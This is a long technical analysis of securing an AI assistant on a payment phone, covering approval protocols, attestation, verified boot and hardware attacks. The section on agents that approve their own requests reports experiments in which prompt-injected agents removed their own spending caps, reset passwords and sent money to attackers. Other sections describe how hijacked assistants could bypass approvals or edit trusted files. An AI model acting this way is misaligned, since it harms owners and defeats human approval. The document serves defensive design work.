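The developer's consent is harder to establish. When a shopping app offers agents a function to add items to a list, its developer has chosen what agents may do and can check each request. Screen automation uses buttons that the developer made for people. A bank might have assumed that whoever pressed "send" had read the amount above it. Android lets developers mark a window as secure to keep its contents out of ordinary screenshots. Developers would have a real veto over automation only if a control like this also applied to the preinstalled assistant.

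Screen automation could break the 50-euro promise on the payment phone without any flaw in Android. If the owner lets the assistant operate the bank's app, a hijacked assistant can enter a payment of 400 euros and press "send". The mediator never receives the request. The kernel still keeps the assistant out of the bank app's memory and files, but the attacker can make the payment without access to either.

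The designers therefore have to exclude from automation the bank's app, any browser in which the owner is logged in to the bank, and the settings screen where the owner can change the payment limit or add exceptions. Gemini can operate only the apps its user allows, which helps, but an owner who wants a useful assistant may allow too many. If a guarantee depends on these exclusions, the designers should state who makes them and whether the assistant could change them by operating the settings itself.

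### Kernel flaws

Most of these protections depend on the device's kernel, which separates user accounts, sessions and AppContainers on Windows, and apps on Android. An attacker who finds a kernel flaw may be able to defeat all of them at once. Running the assistant in a separate account and in an AppContainer makes the flaw harder to reach, but neither protects the mediator once the attacker controls the kernel.

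On the payment device, such an attacker can read the bank credentials from the mediator's memory and send payments directly, or leave the mediator running and keep resetting its record of the day's spending to zero. Either attack removes the 50-euro limit on unapproved payments and the labels that keep calendar text away from strangers. Only the bank's own limit of 1,000 euros a day remains. If the bank also checks the owner's signed approval for each payment beyond the 50-euro limit, the attacker must obtain a signature too, and the difficulty of doing so depends on how the phone asks for approval.

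A promise to repair the kernel reduces how long such an attack can last, but it does not make the kernel correct. Windows updates usually arrive on the second Tuesday of the month, so they are usually 28 or 35 days apart. Someone who starts exploiting a new flaw the day after an update has at least 27 days until the next regular one. If neither the owner nor the bank notices, the attacker could take 27,000 euros in that time. Microsoft can issue an urgent update sooner, but only if it knows about the flaw. A repair may also take more than a month to prepare, and the owner still has to install it.

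A virtual machine adds a second barrier that relies on different assumptions. If the assistant runs inside one and the mediator runs outside it, a flaw in the assistant's own kernel exposes the assistant's data but not the mediator. To reach the mediator, the attacker needs another flaw, in the hypervisor or in a connection between the two systems. This is a good reason to prefer a virtual machine for an agent that runs code from strangers, even though it uses more memory and starts more slowly than an ordinary process.

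### When trusted programs use what the agent wrote

An attacker may not need to escape a sandbox if they can get a program outside it to act for them. A confined assistant is usually allowed to write files, since it would be of limited use if it couldn't save a document. Other programs later open those files with the owner's full rights. If one of them treats the contents as instructions, the assistant can cause actions that its sandbox would have blocked.

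Suppose the owner allows payments without approval only to a landlord and an electricity company, and keeps the list of approved recipients in a spreadsheet in the Documents folder. The mediator reads the list every morning. The assistant has permission to edit files in Documents, so a hijacked assistant can add a stranger to the list. The next day, the mediator pays the stranger 50 euros. The sandbox, the user accounts and the kernel have all worked correctly, and the daily cap still holds, but the restriction on recipients has failed.

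The risk is greater for programmers, whose tools often run project files automatically. Docker's *Security model* for its agent sandboxes warns that an agent working directly in a shared folder can change files that later run on the host computer during normal development. Docker advises users to review such changes before running the code, and notes that the usual summary of changes does not show all of them.

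An operating system maker's promise to defend a sandbox may not cover attacks in which the sandboxed program stays within its limits. Microsoft similarly limits its promise for Windows Defender Application Control, a feature that lets only approved software run. The company intends to fix flaws in the feature but excludes bypasses that misuse an approved application.

The designers of the payment device can fix the spreadsheet problem by moving the list of recipients somewhere the assistant cannot write. For files the assistant has to edit, they can give it a copy and let a separate program or the owner decide which changes to accept. Docker offers a version of this in which the agent works on a clone of the project. The copy helps only if somebody examines the changes before a trusted program uses them.

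## What the user's approval proves

Many designs leave their riskiest decisions to the owner. On the payment phone, a payment that takes the day's total above 50 euros needs the owner's approval, signed with a key in the phone's secure hardware. A valid signature only proves that the key signed a certain string of bytes. To conclude that the owner agreed to pay the plumber 400 euros, the bank also has to trust that:

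- the screen showed the owner the payment that was really waiting,
- a person responded, not a program, and
- the signature covers the recipient and amount that the owner saw.

An attacker can get a valid signature for a payment the owner never agreed to if the device fails to show the real payment, check that the owner pressed the button, or include the payment details in the signature. A false screen can show a payment of 4 euros to a bakery while the device signs a different one. A program can press the button itself. If the signature covers only the word "yes", an attacker can attach it to a different payment.

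European payment law already addresses part of this problem. *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, a chapter of the EU's payment rules, requires that the payer knows the amount and the payee, and that the authentication code is specific to both. However, according to a question put to the EBA, the EU's banking authority, some hardware tokens accept only digits, so they cannot compute a code over a full international account number, which contains letters. A code that covers only part of the number is also valid for any other account that shares that part.

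### Agents that approve their own requests

*I-HITL* tested approval steps that an agent could complete without its owner. In one experiment, an agent had a cryptocurrency wallet with a 10-dollar spending cap. Before anyone could change the cap, the wallet company, Circle, emailed the owner a one-time code. The agent could also read the owner's email, and its only task was to summarise new messages.

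With seven of the ten models tested, malicious emails got the agent to remove its own cap in at least one of 50 runs. In a similar experiment, agents running on five of the ten models reset the owner's Amazon password. No attack succeeded against the Claude models. In one run that the researchers allowed to finish, the agent sent 1,000 dollars to the attacker's wallet. The emailed code had proved only that a person or program could read the inbox. Circle now warns users not to give agents unrestricted access to their email.

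An approval button on the phone's screen can fail in the same way. A hijacked agent can press "approve" itself unless the operating system shields the prompt from the accessibility tools that phone agents often use.

### The I-HITL model

*I-HITL* (inalienable human-in-the-loop) means a human approval that the agent cannot take over. The human reaches the bank only through a phone or computer that the agent fully controls. The bank is honest and carries out exactly what the human approved, and the agent cannot physically press buttons.

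A protocol has to meet two requirements. If an honest owner approves a payment and nobody interferes, the bank must accept it. An attacker must not be able to get the bank to accept a payment that the owner did not see and approve.

No protocol can meet both requirements with only these three parties. Suppose a protocol meets the first. The agent can run a program that imitates the owner and have it answer yes to the bank's request. The bank receives exactly the messages a real approval would have produced, so it accepts the payment, although the owner has seen nothing. The formal model assumes that the owner and the bank share no secret beforehand. In practice they could share a PIN, but it would not help for long, since the agent could copy it the first time the owner typed it on the corrupted phone.

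The protocol therefore needs a trusted entity outside the agent's control, with a protected link to the owner and another to the bank. On each link, the entity must either send something the agent cannot read or receive something the agent cannot forge. *I-HITL* proves that these conditions are necessary and sufficient.

For example, a separate device could show "400 euros to the plumber" with a fresh code on a screen the agent cannot read. The owner types the code into the phone, which passes it to the device, and the device signs the payment. The agent learns the code only after the owner has decided to use it, and the code works only for that payment. The proof assumes the codes are impossible to guess, so a real device would need a long code or a strict limit on attempts. Alternatively, the device could show the payment on a screen the agent cannot alter and sign it when the owner presses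 a physical button.

The bank also has to know that the key belongs to the owner's device. Otherwise the agent could register its own key during setup and approve everything afterwards. Some devices solve this with an attestation, backed by the manufacturer's key, that they generated the signing key internally and will not release it.

*I-HITL* distinguishes a weak guarantee, which assumes an honest owner, from a strong one, which holds even if the owner tries to delegate approvals to the agent. The weak guarantee is enough for an owner who only wants protection from a hijacked assistant, but a bank that also distrusts its customers needs the strong one.

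### Prompts drawn by the operating system

*I-HITL* includes a prototype, Countersign, that provides the strong guarantee using an ordinary phone. On Android, it stops other apps from drawing over its approval screen and checks that nothing covers the window. The owner approves with a fingerprint or another biometric, which the sensor sends to secure hardware instead of to the operating system. An agent that can only draw on the screen and inject taps therefore cannot fake an approval.

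A compromised kernel can show the owner one payment and submit another for signing, because the secure hardware receives confirmation that the fingerprint matched but no record of what was on the screen. Countersign tries to exclude this case by requiring each approval to come with a fresh report from Google that the phone runs unmodified software. But Android measures the system only at startup, so the report may miss an attacker who has taken over the kernel since the last restart. The iPhone version has to assume that nobody has compromised the operating system since enrolment.

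In the *I-HITL* model, the phone is the trusted entity and the agent may control a different computer. If the assistant runs on a laptop, an attacker has to compromise both machines to forge an approval. On the payment phone, the assistant and the approval prompt share a kernel, so an attacker who compromises that kernel can forge an approval.

### Buttons wired to secure hardware

Apple's *Secure intent and connections to the Secure Enclave* describes a physical link from a button to the secure hardware. On an iPhone with Face ID, the owner double-presses the side button to confirm an Apple Pay transaction. Apple designed the link so that even software running in the kernel cannot fake the press.

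This is strong evidence that a person pressed the button, but the ordinary user interface displays the prompt asking for the press. If the payment phone relied on such a button and a prompt drawn by the kernel, an attacker who controlled the kernel could display the bakery payment, wait for a genuine double press and use it to approve 900 euros to a stranger. *I-HITL* finds the same gap in security keys without screens, which plug into a computer and sign when the owner touches them. It classes these devices as providing neither the weak nor the strong guarantee, even though the keys they sign with cannot leave the device.

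### Prompts drawn by secure hardware

Closing this gap on a single phone requires secure hardware that controls the screen as well as the button. Android's *Protected Confirmation* describes such a system, introduced with Android 9 for phones with suitable hardware. With the bank checking the result, it works as follows:

1. The bank sends the phone a random number that it will accept only once.
2. The phone's trusted execution environment takes over the screen and displays the payment. It ignores all input for at least a second, so that the owner has time to react to an unexpected prompt.
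3. If the owner confirms, the secure hardware produces a statement containing the displayed text and the random number. The phone signs it with a key that works only after such a confirmation.
4. The bank checks the signature and the number, and compares the text with the payment it is about to make.

The last comparison is essential because the user has approved only the text, as Android's *ConfirmationPrompt* documentation warns. An app could attach a hidden instruction to pay somebody else, and a bank that followed it would defeat the procedure.

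Android's Protected Confirmation is meant to work even if an attacker has replaced the kernel. *Protected confirmation implementation* therefore requires that no component under the kernel's control can signal on the wire to a physical confirmation button. The phone must show the text in full or cancel the transaction, and it must not rotate the screen, since a compromised system could use rotation to mislead the owner about the text or buttons. The display firmware must also be trustworthy, so it is part of the trusted computing base.

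Few designers can count on having Android Protected Confirmation. OmniROM's *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, a copy of a change to Android's code, says that phone makers found the device-specific software expensive to maintain and that few app developers used the feature. It acknowledges that the more common alternatives are less secure. A later change reversed the deprecation notice to fix an "inadvertent partial deprecation", according to OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"*. However, *I-HITL* still describes the feature as deprecated and urges phone makers to bring back something like it.

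Apple has built a much smaller trusted display into the MacBook Neo. Apple's *Mac on-screen camera indicator light* states that untrusted software, even in the kernel, should be unable to turn on the laptop's camera without lighting an indicator on the screen. In a message published by Willison (2026), the developer Guilherme Rambo explains that a part of the chip separate from the kernel draws the light directly onto the screen hardware. A payment prompt is harder to build because it has to display changing text and receive an answer.

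### Separate approval devices

A hardware wallet, a small device that holds signing keys for cryptocurrency, has its own screen and buttons. The agent cannot run code on the wallet, so even an attacker who controls every part of the phone cannot alter what the wallet shows. Countersign also runs on wallets made by Ledger, where it achieves the strong guarantee with a smaller trusted computing base than on a phone. Ledger's existing apps do not provide this guarantee, and a bank would have to support the Countersign app.

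Some banks already issue handheld card readers. The owner inserts a bank card, types the PIN and payment details into the reader, and copies the resulting code into the phone or computer. *I-HITL* finds that these readers provide only the weak guarantee, because an owner could leave the card in a reader connected to the computer and give the agent the PIN.

The comparison below assumes that the bank checks each signature against the payment. "Wholly corrupted phone" includes its secure hardware.

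| Approval method | Agent that draws on the screen and injects taps | Compromised kernel | Wholly corrupted phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt with an on-screen button | Holds only if the system blocks both | Fails | Fails |
| System prompt with a wired button | Holds if the system blocks overlays | Proves a press, but not what the owner saw | Fails |
| Prompt and input controlled by secure hardware | Holds | Holds | Fails |
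| Separate device with its own screen and input | Holds | Holds | Holds |

A phone's secure hardware can also lose its keys, in which case an attacker can sign payments without displaying any prompt at all.

Fallback methods can undo these protections. *I-HITL* notes that many authenticator apps let users switch to text messages or restore their keys from a backup. If the bank accepts a text message whenever the secure prompt is unavailable, an attacker who controls the kernel can block the prompt and read the message.

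### Holding a compromised kernel to 50 euros

If the mediator checks approvals, an attacker who controls the kernel is limited only by the bank's cap of 1,000 euros a day. Suppose instead that the bank tracks the daily total and requires a signed approval for any payment that would take it above 50 euros, and that the phone's secure hardware displays the prompt. The attacker can still send payment requests but can take only 50 euros a day without the owner's approval, which reduces the possible loss over 30 days from 30,000 euros to 1,500.

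For this promise, the bank's systems and the secure hardware, including the firmware that drives the display, replace the mediator and the kernel in the trusted computing base.

The bank has to apply the limit to the day's total. If it asked for approval only when a single payment exceeded 50 euros, the attacker could send 1,000 euros in twenty payments of 50 without triggering an approval prompt. The bank also has to require the same kind of approval before anyone raises the limit or registers a new signing key. Otherwise the attacker could change the rules first, as the agents did with Circle's wallet.

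### Tired, deceived and coerced owners

Even a perfect approval prompt proves only that the owner saw a text and agreed to it. *I-HITL* leaves out of scope whether people read and understand requests before approving them.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents and found that the agents mostly relied on frequent prompts or on AI reviewers that gave users little insight or control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action covered by a permission policy, and the researchers found no way to grant approval in advance. They cite earlier research showing that people overwhelmed by prompts often grant too much.

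An attacker can exploit this by asking repeatedly. If an owner approves one prompt in ten without reading it, an attacker who can trigger ten independent prompts has a 65% chance of getting at least one approval. With a limit of three prompts, the chance is 27%. A real owner might become suspicious after several strange requests, or might get annoyed and approve one to stop the prompts.

An owner can read every prompt and still be deceived. An attacker who controls the kernel can replace the account number on a plumber's invoice with their own before the owner opens it. The secure prompt then correctly shows a payment of 400 euros to the attacker's account, and the owner approves it because the account number matches the altered invoice.

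In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 303 people who worked with compromised agents on realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or managing email. Only 8.6% noticed the attack, although 75.3% felt confident they could spot AI risks. Technical experts did worse in some scenarios. The participants were judging an assistant's work, so the 8.6% figure does not show how often people would approve a fraudulent payment on a secure prompt. But it gives designers little reason to assume owners will notice when an assistant has misled them.

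Li and colleagues found that warnings work best when they interrupt people and are easy to check. On the payment phone, the bank could require the prompt to include "You have never paid this account before". The owner could check this from memory, and the attacker could not remove it, because the bank would reject an approval with different text.

Prompts can also mislead by showing only one step at a time. Suppose an owner wants to spend no more than 500 euros on a trip. The assistant asks for approval of a 300-euro flight and, two days later, a 280-euro hotel. Both prompts are accurate, but together the payments exceed the owner's limit. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes showing the user what the pending action would complete, using a trusted record of earlier steps. The second prompt would then show a total of 580 euros.

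Coercion is harder to address through the prompt, because when a robber or an abusive partner forces the owner to press the button, the display is still accurate, the input still comes from a person and the signature still covers the right payment. The bank's cap of 1,000 euros a day still reduces the loss, as long as the owner cannot raise it immediately. The bank could also hold the first payment to a new recipient for a day, which would give the owner time to reach safety and cancel it.

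### Predicting the owner's decisions

Software could spare owners some of these prompts by predicting their answers. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collected valid responses from 203 people in the United States, who decided whether an imagined assistant could share particular data with particular tools, such as a passport number with a travel service. The researchers built a predictor that combines a language model, which is given a person's earlier decisions, with a method that finds other people who made similar choices.

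They tested it on 7,563 decisions by 181 of the participants, and it predicted 85.1% correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when they counted only its most confident predictions, but these covered 25.9% of the requests, so owners would still have to answer the rest.

The overall accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because 69% of the decisions in the test were approvals, so a program that approved everything would have scored the same 69%. The predictor is much more selective, but it still granted about 15% of the requests that people had refused. The test also included only "always share" and "never share" answers. It left out the cases in which participants wanted the assistant to ask again, which may well be the hardest to predict.

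The predictor was only 59.1% accurate for payment details, mostly because it withheld details that people would have shared. Wrongly withholding details is safer than wrongly sharing them, though it would send many requests back to the owner.

Correctly predicted choices can still be unsafe. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed certain data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A system that perfectly predicted an owner's choices would repeat these mistakes without giving the owner a chance to reconsider.

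Wu and colleagues assume that third-party tools may be malicious but that the permission assistant is trustworthy. They envision running the assistant in the software around the agent's language model, where the model has no direct access to it, and they leave its secure implementation to other work. An attacker who can run code in that software could make the assistant approve anything. If the payment phone used such an assistant, the assistant would be part of the trusted computing base for every decision it made automatically. The designers could limit the damage by letting it answer routine data requests while the bank still required the owner's signed approval for payments above 50 euros.

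## The hardware root of trust and what its compromise voids

The payment phone's guarantees hold only if it is running the kernel and mediator its maker intended and its secure hardware protects the approval key. The owner cannot confirm this by looking at the screen, because an altered kernel can draw the same screen. Phones and laptops therefore check their software as they start, beginning with code that attackers cannot easily replace. Many can also send a signed report of the result to a remote party such as a bank.

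### Verified boot

In verified boot, each piece of startup software checks the next one before running it. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes the sequence on an iPhone. The processor first runs the Boot ROM, which contains an Apple public key. The Boot ROM computes a fingerprint of iBoot, the program that loads the operating system, and uses the key to confirm that Apple signed that fingerprint. It then runs iBoot, which checks the kernel in the same way. If a check fails, the phone stops, and the owner has to connect it to a computer and restore it to factory settings.

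According to the Android Open Source Project's *Verified Boot*, Android extends the chain past the kernel to the sections of storage that hold the system and the phone maker's software. The chain covers an agent that the maker installs there, but not one that the owner adds later. Android also has rollback protection, which stops a phone from going back to an older version of the system. Without it, an attacker could install an old kernel with a known flaw, and the kernel would pass the check because the maker had signed it.

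Arbaugh, Farber and Smith (1996), in *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture*, set out the reasoning behind such a chain as an induction. Let L₀ be the fixed first code and L₁, L₂ and so on the later stages. Iᵢ is true if stage i is genuine, and Vᵢ(Lᵢ₊₁) is true if stage i has checked the next stage and found its signature valid. Then:

> I₀ = true
>
> Iᵢ₊₁ = Iᵢ ∧ Vᵢ(Lᵢ₊₁)

On the iPhone, the Boot ROM is assumed to be genuine. It runs iBoot only if iBoot's signature is valid, and iBoot checks the kernel the same way, so both are genuine too. If a check fails, no later stage can be trusted, so the phone has to stop booting.

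The argument needs several premises:

- The first code and the processor are genuine. Arbaugh and colleagues assume that the attacker is unable or unwilling to replace them.
- Every stage carries out its check correctly, on all the code it is about to run, and nothing changes that code between the check and its use.
- Only code that the maker approved has a valid signature, so the maker must keep its private key secret.

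The second premise took extra work to meet on the personal computers of 1996, because they handed control to code stored on each expansion card. A single unchecked graphics card would have broken the chain, so Arbaugh and colleagues had to check them all. They estimated that all the checks together would add about 0.17 seconds to the startup of a PC with a 90-megahertz processor.

The induction establishes only which kernel started. For that kernel to stay unaltered while it runs, the hardware must also protect its memory.

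### Attestation

Verified boot can stop a phone from starting altered software, but it doesn't give the bank information about the phone, as attestation does. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is a document from the body that sets internet standards. It divides attestation among three roles: an attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier judges the evidence, and a relying party acts on the judgement. Here the phone is the attester, the bank is the relying party, and the verifier could be the phone's maker or the bank itself.

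1. As the phone starts, the fixed boot code measures the bootloader, which means recording its fingerprint, and stores the result where the bootloader cannot change it. The bootloader then measures the kernel.
2. When the phone requests a payment, the bank sends it a random number that the bank has never used before.
3. The phone's secure hardware signs a report containing the measurements and the number, using a key that the maker has certified.
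4. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate, and compares the measurements with a list of known good values.
5. The bank applies its own policy. It might accept the payment, give the phone a lower daily limit or refuse to deal with it.

The random number prevents an attacker from recording a good report and resending it after compromising the phone. Birkholz and colleagues also describe a "passport" arrangement, in which the phone obtains the verifier's judgement in advance and shows it to several parties. The bank must then decide how old a judgement it will accept, because a phone compromised on Tuesday can still present a passport issued on Monday.

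No earlier stage can measure the first code that runs, so the manufacturer has to vouch for it. The bank therefore relies on the manufacturer's assurance about the root, no matter how many signatures it checks.

### What a genuine report leaves open

A signature identifies who approved a piece of code, and a measurement identifies which code the device loaded, but neither shows that the code is free of flaws. *When Agents Handle Secrets* describes an attack on systems that run only part of a language model inside a trusted execution environment. These systems reused precomputed secret values to save time, and the attack exploited this reuse to recover the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model in about six minutes. Attestation would still have correctly shown that the intended software was running. A model poisoned during training would pass the same check.

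Attestation can't detect prompt injection either. Suppose the payment phone restarts at 6:55 and loads exactly the software its maker signed. At 7:00 the assistant reads a malicious email and sends the mediator a request to pay a stranger 40 euros. If the bank requests an attestation report at that moment, the report can correctly show that the phone's kernel, mediator and assistant are genuine, because the email changed what the model proposes without changing any of the code the phone measured.

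The measurement may also not cover settings and the assistant's stored notes. If the phone measures the mediator's program but not its settings file, the report looks the same whatever the daily limit is. The designers can include the limit in the measurement, but not the notes, which change every day and have no known good value to compare them with.

### AgenTEE

Attestation is easier to interpret when it covers a small protected area instead of a whole operating system. On many phones, Arm's TrustZone provides such an area by dividing the processor into an ordinary world and a secure one. Linaro, which works on Arm software, explains that the platform's vendor typically owns the whole secure world. This suits a few fixed services, but it cannot keep apart the software of several companies that distrust one another. Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) adds "realms", virtual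 machines whose memory cannot be accessed by the ordinary operating system or the hypervisor that manages them.

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) uses realms to run an agent on its owner's device. The companies that supply the agent, the model and the third-party apps do not trust one another or the device's ordinary operating system. They want to protect the agent's code and standing instructions, the model's weights, and the login keys that apps use. The user, by contrast, trusts the whole device.

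Each company's software runs in a separate realm. The device first loads a publicly available program into the realm. This program opens an encrypted connection to the company and sends a signed attestation report. After checking the report, the company sends the secret part of its software, such as the weights. The realms also attest to one another before exchanging data through shared memory that the operating system cannot read.

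All the companies have to trust the processor and two pieces of firmware, the Monitor and the Realm Management Monitor (RMM). The RMM has about 27,000 lines of code, compared with about 300,000 for the hypervisor that CCA removes from the trusted computing base. But the RMM separates all the realms, so one serious flaw in it could expose the agent, the model and the apps together.

No CCA hardware was commercially available, so Abdollahi and colleagues tested AgenTEE on a development board with a prototype of the architecture. They ran two agents, a chatbot and a travel planner, with two small models. Complete queries took 4.1% to 5.1% longer than with ordinary processes. With the larger model, for example, the chatbot took 289.6 seconds instead of 277.8. Compared with ordinary virtual machines, queries took 1.0% to 2.5% longer.

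These overheads are low enough that speed is a poor reason to reject the design, but they are preliminary because each is based on the median of nine queries on a slow board. The prototype also ran the model without a protected graphics processor or other accelerator. A later extension of CCA should allow one, and the overhead could then be different.

AgenTEE excludes physical attacks, side channels, broken cryptography and any failure of CCA's own guarantees. It also excludes cases where the user cannot trust the ordinary operating system. This last exclusion matters on the payment phone because the owner types requests into an ordinary app. A compromised kernel could read or change those requests, or invent new ones, even though it could not read the agent's standing instructions inside the realm.

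The designers could put the mediator in a realm as well. This would protect it from a compromised kernel much as a Windows enclave would, but the owner's approvals would still pass through the ordinary operating system.

### Four assumptions and the remaining risks

*When Agents Handle Secrets* lists four assumptions behind protection of this kind:

- The hardware root of trust, including its measurement and attestation functions, works as specified.
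- The measured code is the code that the relying party intends to trust.
- Nobody can break the standard cryptography.
- The verifier checks the report, its freshness and the relevant policy before releasing secrets or accepting results.

The fourth depends on people and computers outside the phone. A bank that doesn't check the random number will accept an old report, even if the phone's chip is secure.

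Even if all four assumptions hold, an attacker who controls the operating system may be able to return a protected virtual machine to an earlier saved state. Suppose the mediator's realm saves a running total of zero at midnight. The attacker takes 50 euros, restores the midnight copy and takes another 50. After nineteen restorations, the attacker has stolen 1,000 euros, and only the bank's limit stops the next payment. Attesting to the mediator's code does not reveal the problem, because every copy is genuine. The designers need either a hardware counter that can only go up or a running total kept by the bank.

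The operating system can also observe when the realms communicate and how much data they exchange. If the assistant contacts a clinic's booking service every Monday, that pattern reveals something about the owner even though the messages are encrypted. The operating system can also prevent the mediator from running, in which case the 50-euro promise would still hold but the owner could not pay the rent.

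The threat is different when the agent runs in the cloud instead of on the user's own device. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the adversary controls the cloud provider's hypervisor, operating system, network and storage. Its system, Omega, protects agents and their models with security features in AMD processors and NVIDIA graphics processors. Omega also checks the agents' tool calls against a policy, since isolation alone would not stop a hijacked agent from sending data out. Like AgenTEE, Omega's threat model excludes physical attacks. On a phone, that exclusion mostly concerns thieves and others who get hold of the device. It is harder to accept in the cloud, because the suspected operator has physical access to the machine.

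### Three ways the root can fail

The first assumption, that the hardware root works as specified, has failed in practice. In the three cases below, attackers or researchers exploited a flaw in unchangeable boot code, a leaked signing key and an undocumented hardware feature.

#### A flaw in unchangeable boot code

In 2019 a researcher published checkm8, an attack on the Boot ROM of every iPhone from the 4S to the X. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, writing for CERT/CC, explain that it lets anyone with the phone and a cable run any code as the phone starts. Apple cannot fix the flaw because the Boot ROM is read-only, so the only certain remedy is to switch to a different phone.

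The boot code on these phones was genuine, as the induction assumes, but it had a bug that let an attacker take control before the code had checked the next stage. However, the attacker's changes disappeared when the phone restarted, and Hatleback and colleagues note that information protected by the Secure Enclave stayed out of reach without the owner's PIN or fingerprint.

Newer phones have the same kind of problem. MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026) describes usbliter8, an attack that lets unsigned software start on models from the iPhone XS to the iPhone 11. It also needs physical access, so it mainly endangers seized, stolen or unattended devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*. The attack does not directly affect the Secure Enclave, but the researchers who found it warn that control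 of the boot code opens more ways to attack the Enclave.

TechSpot notes that the iPhone 11 can still run iOS 27, so a report that a phone has the latest software does not show that its boot code is sound.

#### A leaked signing key

Many PCs use a form of verified boot called Secure Boot, which depends on a top-level Platform Key. The firmware company American Megatrends supplied computer makers with test keys, including one labelled "DO NOT TRUST", and some makers left them in finished products. *PKFail*, a summary of findings by the security firm Binarly, reports that hundreds of products used such a key and that the private half of one had leaked, which affected millions of devices.

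Anyone with that private key can sign malicious startup software for the affected machines. CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) warns that this software would run with the highest privileges and might survive an operating system reinstall. The attacker still has to get the software onto the machine. Once there, it can pass a startup check that is working correctly, because a valid signature no longer means that the maker approved the software.

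Owners can fix this by installing a firmware update that replaces the key, if the computer's maker provides one. Some other keys are much harder to replace. The key fingerprint used by Boot Guard, a check that runs earlier in startup on many PCs, is fused into the hardware and cannot easily be updated (Binarly, 2025).

#### An undocumented hardware feature

The security company Kaspersky (2023) described an unknown hardware feature that attackers had used in Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign against iPhones. The attack began with an iMessage that the owner did not have to open. After gaining greater privileges, the attackers used the feature, which may have been meant for testing or debugging, to change protected memory and take full control of the phone.

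*New iPhone Exploit Uses Four Zero-Days* (Schneier on Security, 2024) explains that Apple had designed that protection to hold even against someone who could already tamper with the kernel's memory. A threat model that relied on it would have wrongly listed a compromised kernel among the attackers it covered. Apple mitigated the problem with an update, so a hardware weakness is not always permanent.

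The attackers compromised the phone after it had started, so they did not have to defeat verified boot. A report on the software loaded at startup could have been accurate even while they were reading the owner's messages.

| | Flaw in boot code | Leaked signing key | Undocumented hardware feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | checkm8 | PKfail | Operation Triangulation |
| What turned out to be false | Each stage carries out its check correctly | Only approved code has a valid signature | The hardware protects memory after startup |
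| What the attacker needs | The phone and a cable | The private key and a way to install software | A message to the phone and several other flaws |
| Remedy | A different phone | A firmware update with a new key | A software update |

### What falls and what survives

None of these attacks automatically defeats every protection on a device. A designer should still work out the worst case, in which an attacker controls both the startup code and the secure hardware. On the payment phone, the following protections then fail:

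- Boot checks fail because the attacker can start any kernel. Reinstalling the operating system may not help, since the compromised code loads the new copy too.
- Attestation fails because the attacker can load an altered kernel and report the fingerprint of the genuine one. The bank receives a valid signature on a false statement.
- Stored keys, including the approval key, fail because the attacker can use them or copy them.
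- Everything above the root fails as well, including the separation between apps, the mediator's spending cap, the realms and the labels on private data.

The bank's limit of 1,000 euros a day still holds after the compromise. Its requirement for a signed approval above 50 euros a day no longer helps, because the attacker can now produce that signature. The maximum loss over 30 days therefore rises from 1,500 euros to 30,000. If a separate device signs the approvals, the maximum stays at 1,500 euros.

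The bank can prepare for this by setting a lower limit for phone models with known, unrepairable boot flaws, if the maker's certificate identifies the phone's chip. A limit of 200 euros a day would cap losses over 30 days at 6,000 euros. The owner of an iPhone 11 might find the lower limit irritating, particularly since an attacker must handle the phone to exploit the flaw.

Destroying the phone stops an attacker who can only use the key through it, but an attacker who has copied the key can keep signing payments from another computer. The bank then has to cancel the old key and register a new one from a different device, and it must not accept the old key's signature as authorisation for the change.

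## Malicious silicon, invasive attacks and the side-channel gap

AgentKernel and AgenTEE both exclude physical attacks and side channels. These exclusions cover very different attackers: one who alters chips at a factory, one who cuts a chip open in a laboratory, one who has a stolen phone and a cable, and one who only gets a program to run on the device. The last may already belong to the adversary class that the designs claim to withstand.

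| Kind of attack | Access the attacker needs | How far one success can spread |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious silicon: a chip altered in design or manufacture | A position in the chip's design or production | Every chip made from the altered design |
| Invasive attack: opening the chip package | The device and a specialised laboratory | Usually one device |
| Physical attack with the package closed, such as fault injection or memory-bus interception | The device, sometimes for only a few minutes | One device, or every service that trusts a key stolen from it |
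| Side channel or memory disturbance launched by software | The ability to run a program on the device | Every device of an affected model that runs the program |

### Altered chips

Transistors get their electrical behaviour from dopants, impurities that the factory adds to the silicon. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed in *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (2014) that changing the dopants in a few transistors could sabotage a random-number generator derived from one of Intel's designs. The change added no transistors or wires. The sabotage could reduce the unpredictability of each number from 128 bits to any smaller figure the attacker chose, and the numbers still passed the chip's self-test and NIST's tests of randomness.

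Suppose the payment phone's secure hardware derives its approval key from one such number, and the attacker chose 32 bits. Only 2³², or about 4.3 billion, keys are then possible. A computer that checked a million of them per second against the phone's public key would try them all in about 72 minutes, without the attacker having to touch the phone.

On 30 July 2026, a thief emptied 1,196 bitcoin addresses in 41 minutes and took about 70 million dollars. According to The Hacker News, investigators linked the theft to a firmware error in Coldcard hardware wallets, which had made them generate keys with a predictable software routine instead of the chip's random-number generator. An attacker could therefore work out candidate keys without access to the wallets, much as if someone had altered the chips.

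An altered chip can also give an attacker control of the software. In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) manufactured a processor containing a malicious analogue circuit that can be as small as a single logic gate. They assume an attacker who works at the factory and sees only the finished layout. The circuit stays inactive in normal use, and a varied set of test programs failed to activate it. A program written to activate it gains kernel privileges. On the payment phone, a hijacked assistant that can run code could use such a circuit, even if somebody else had planted it years earlier.

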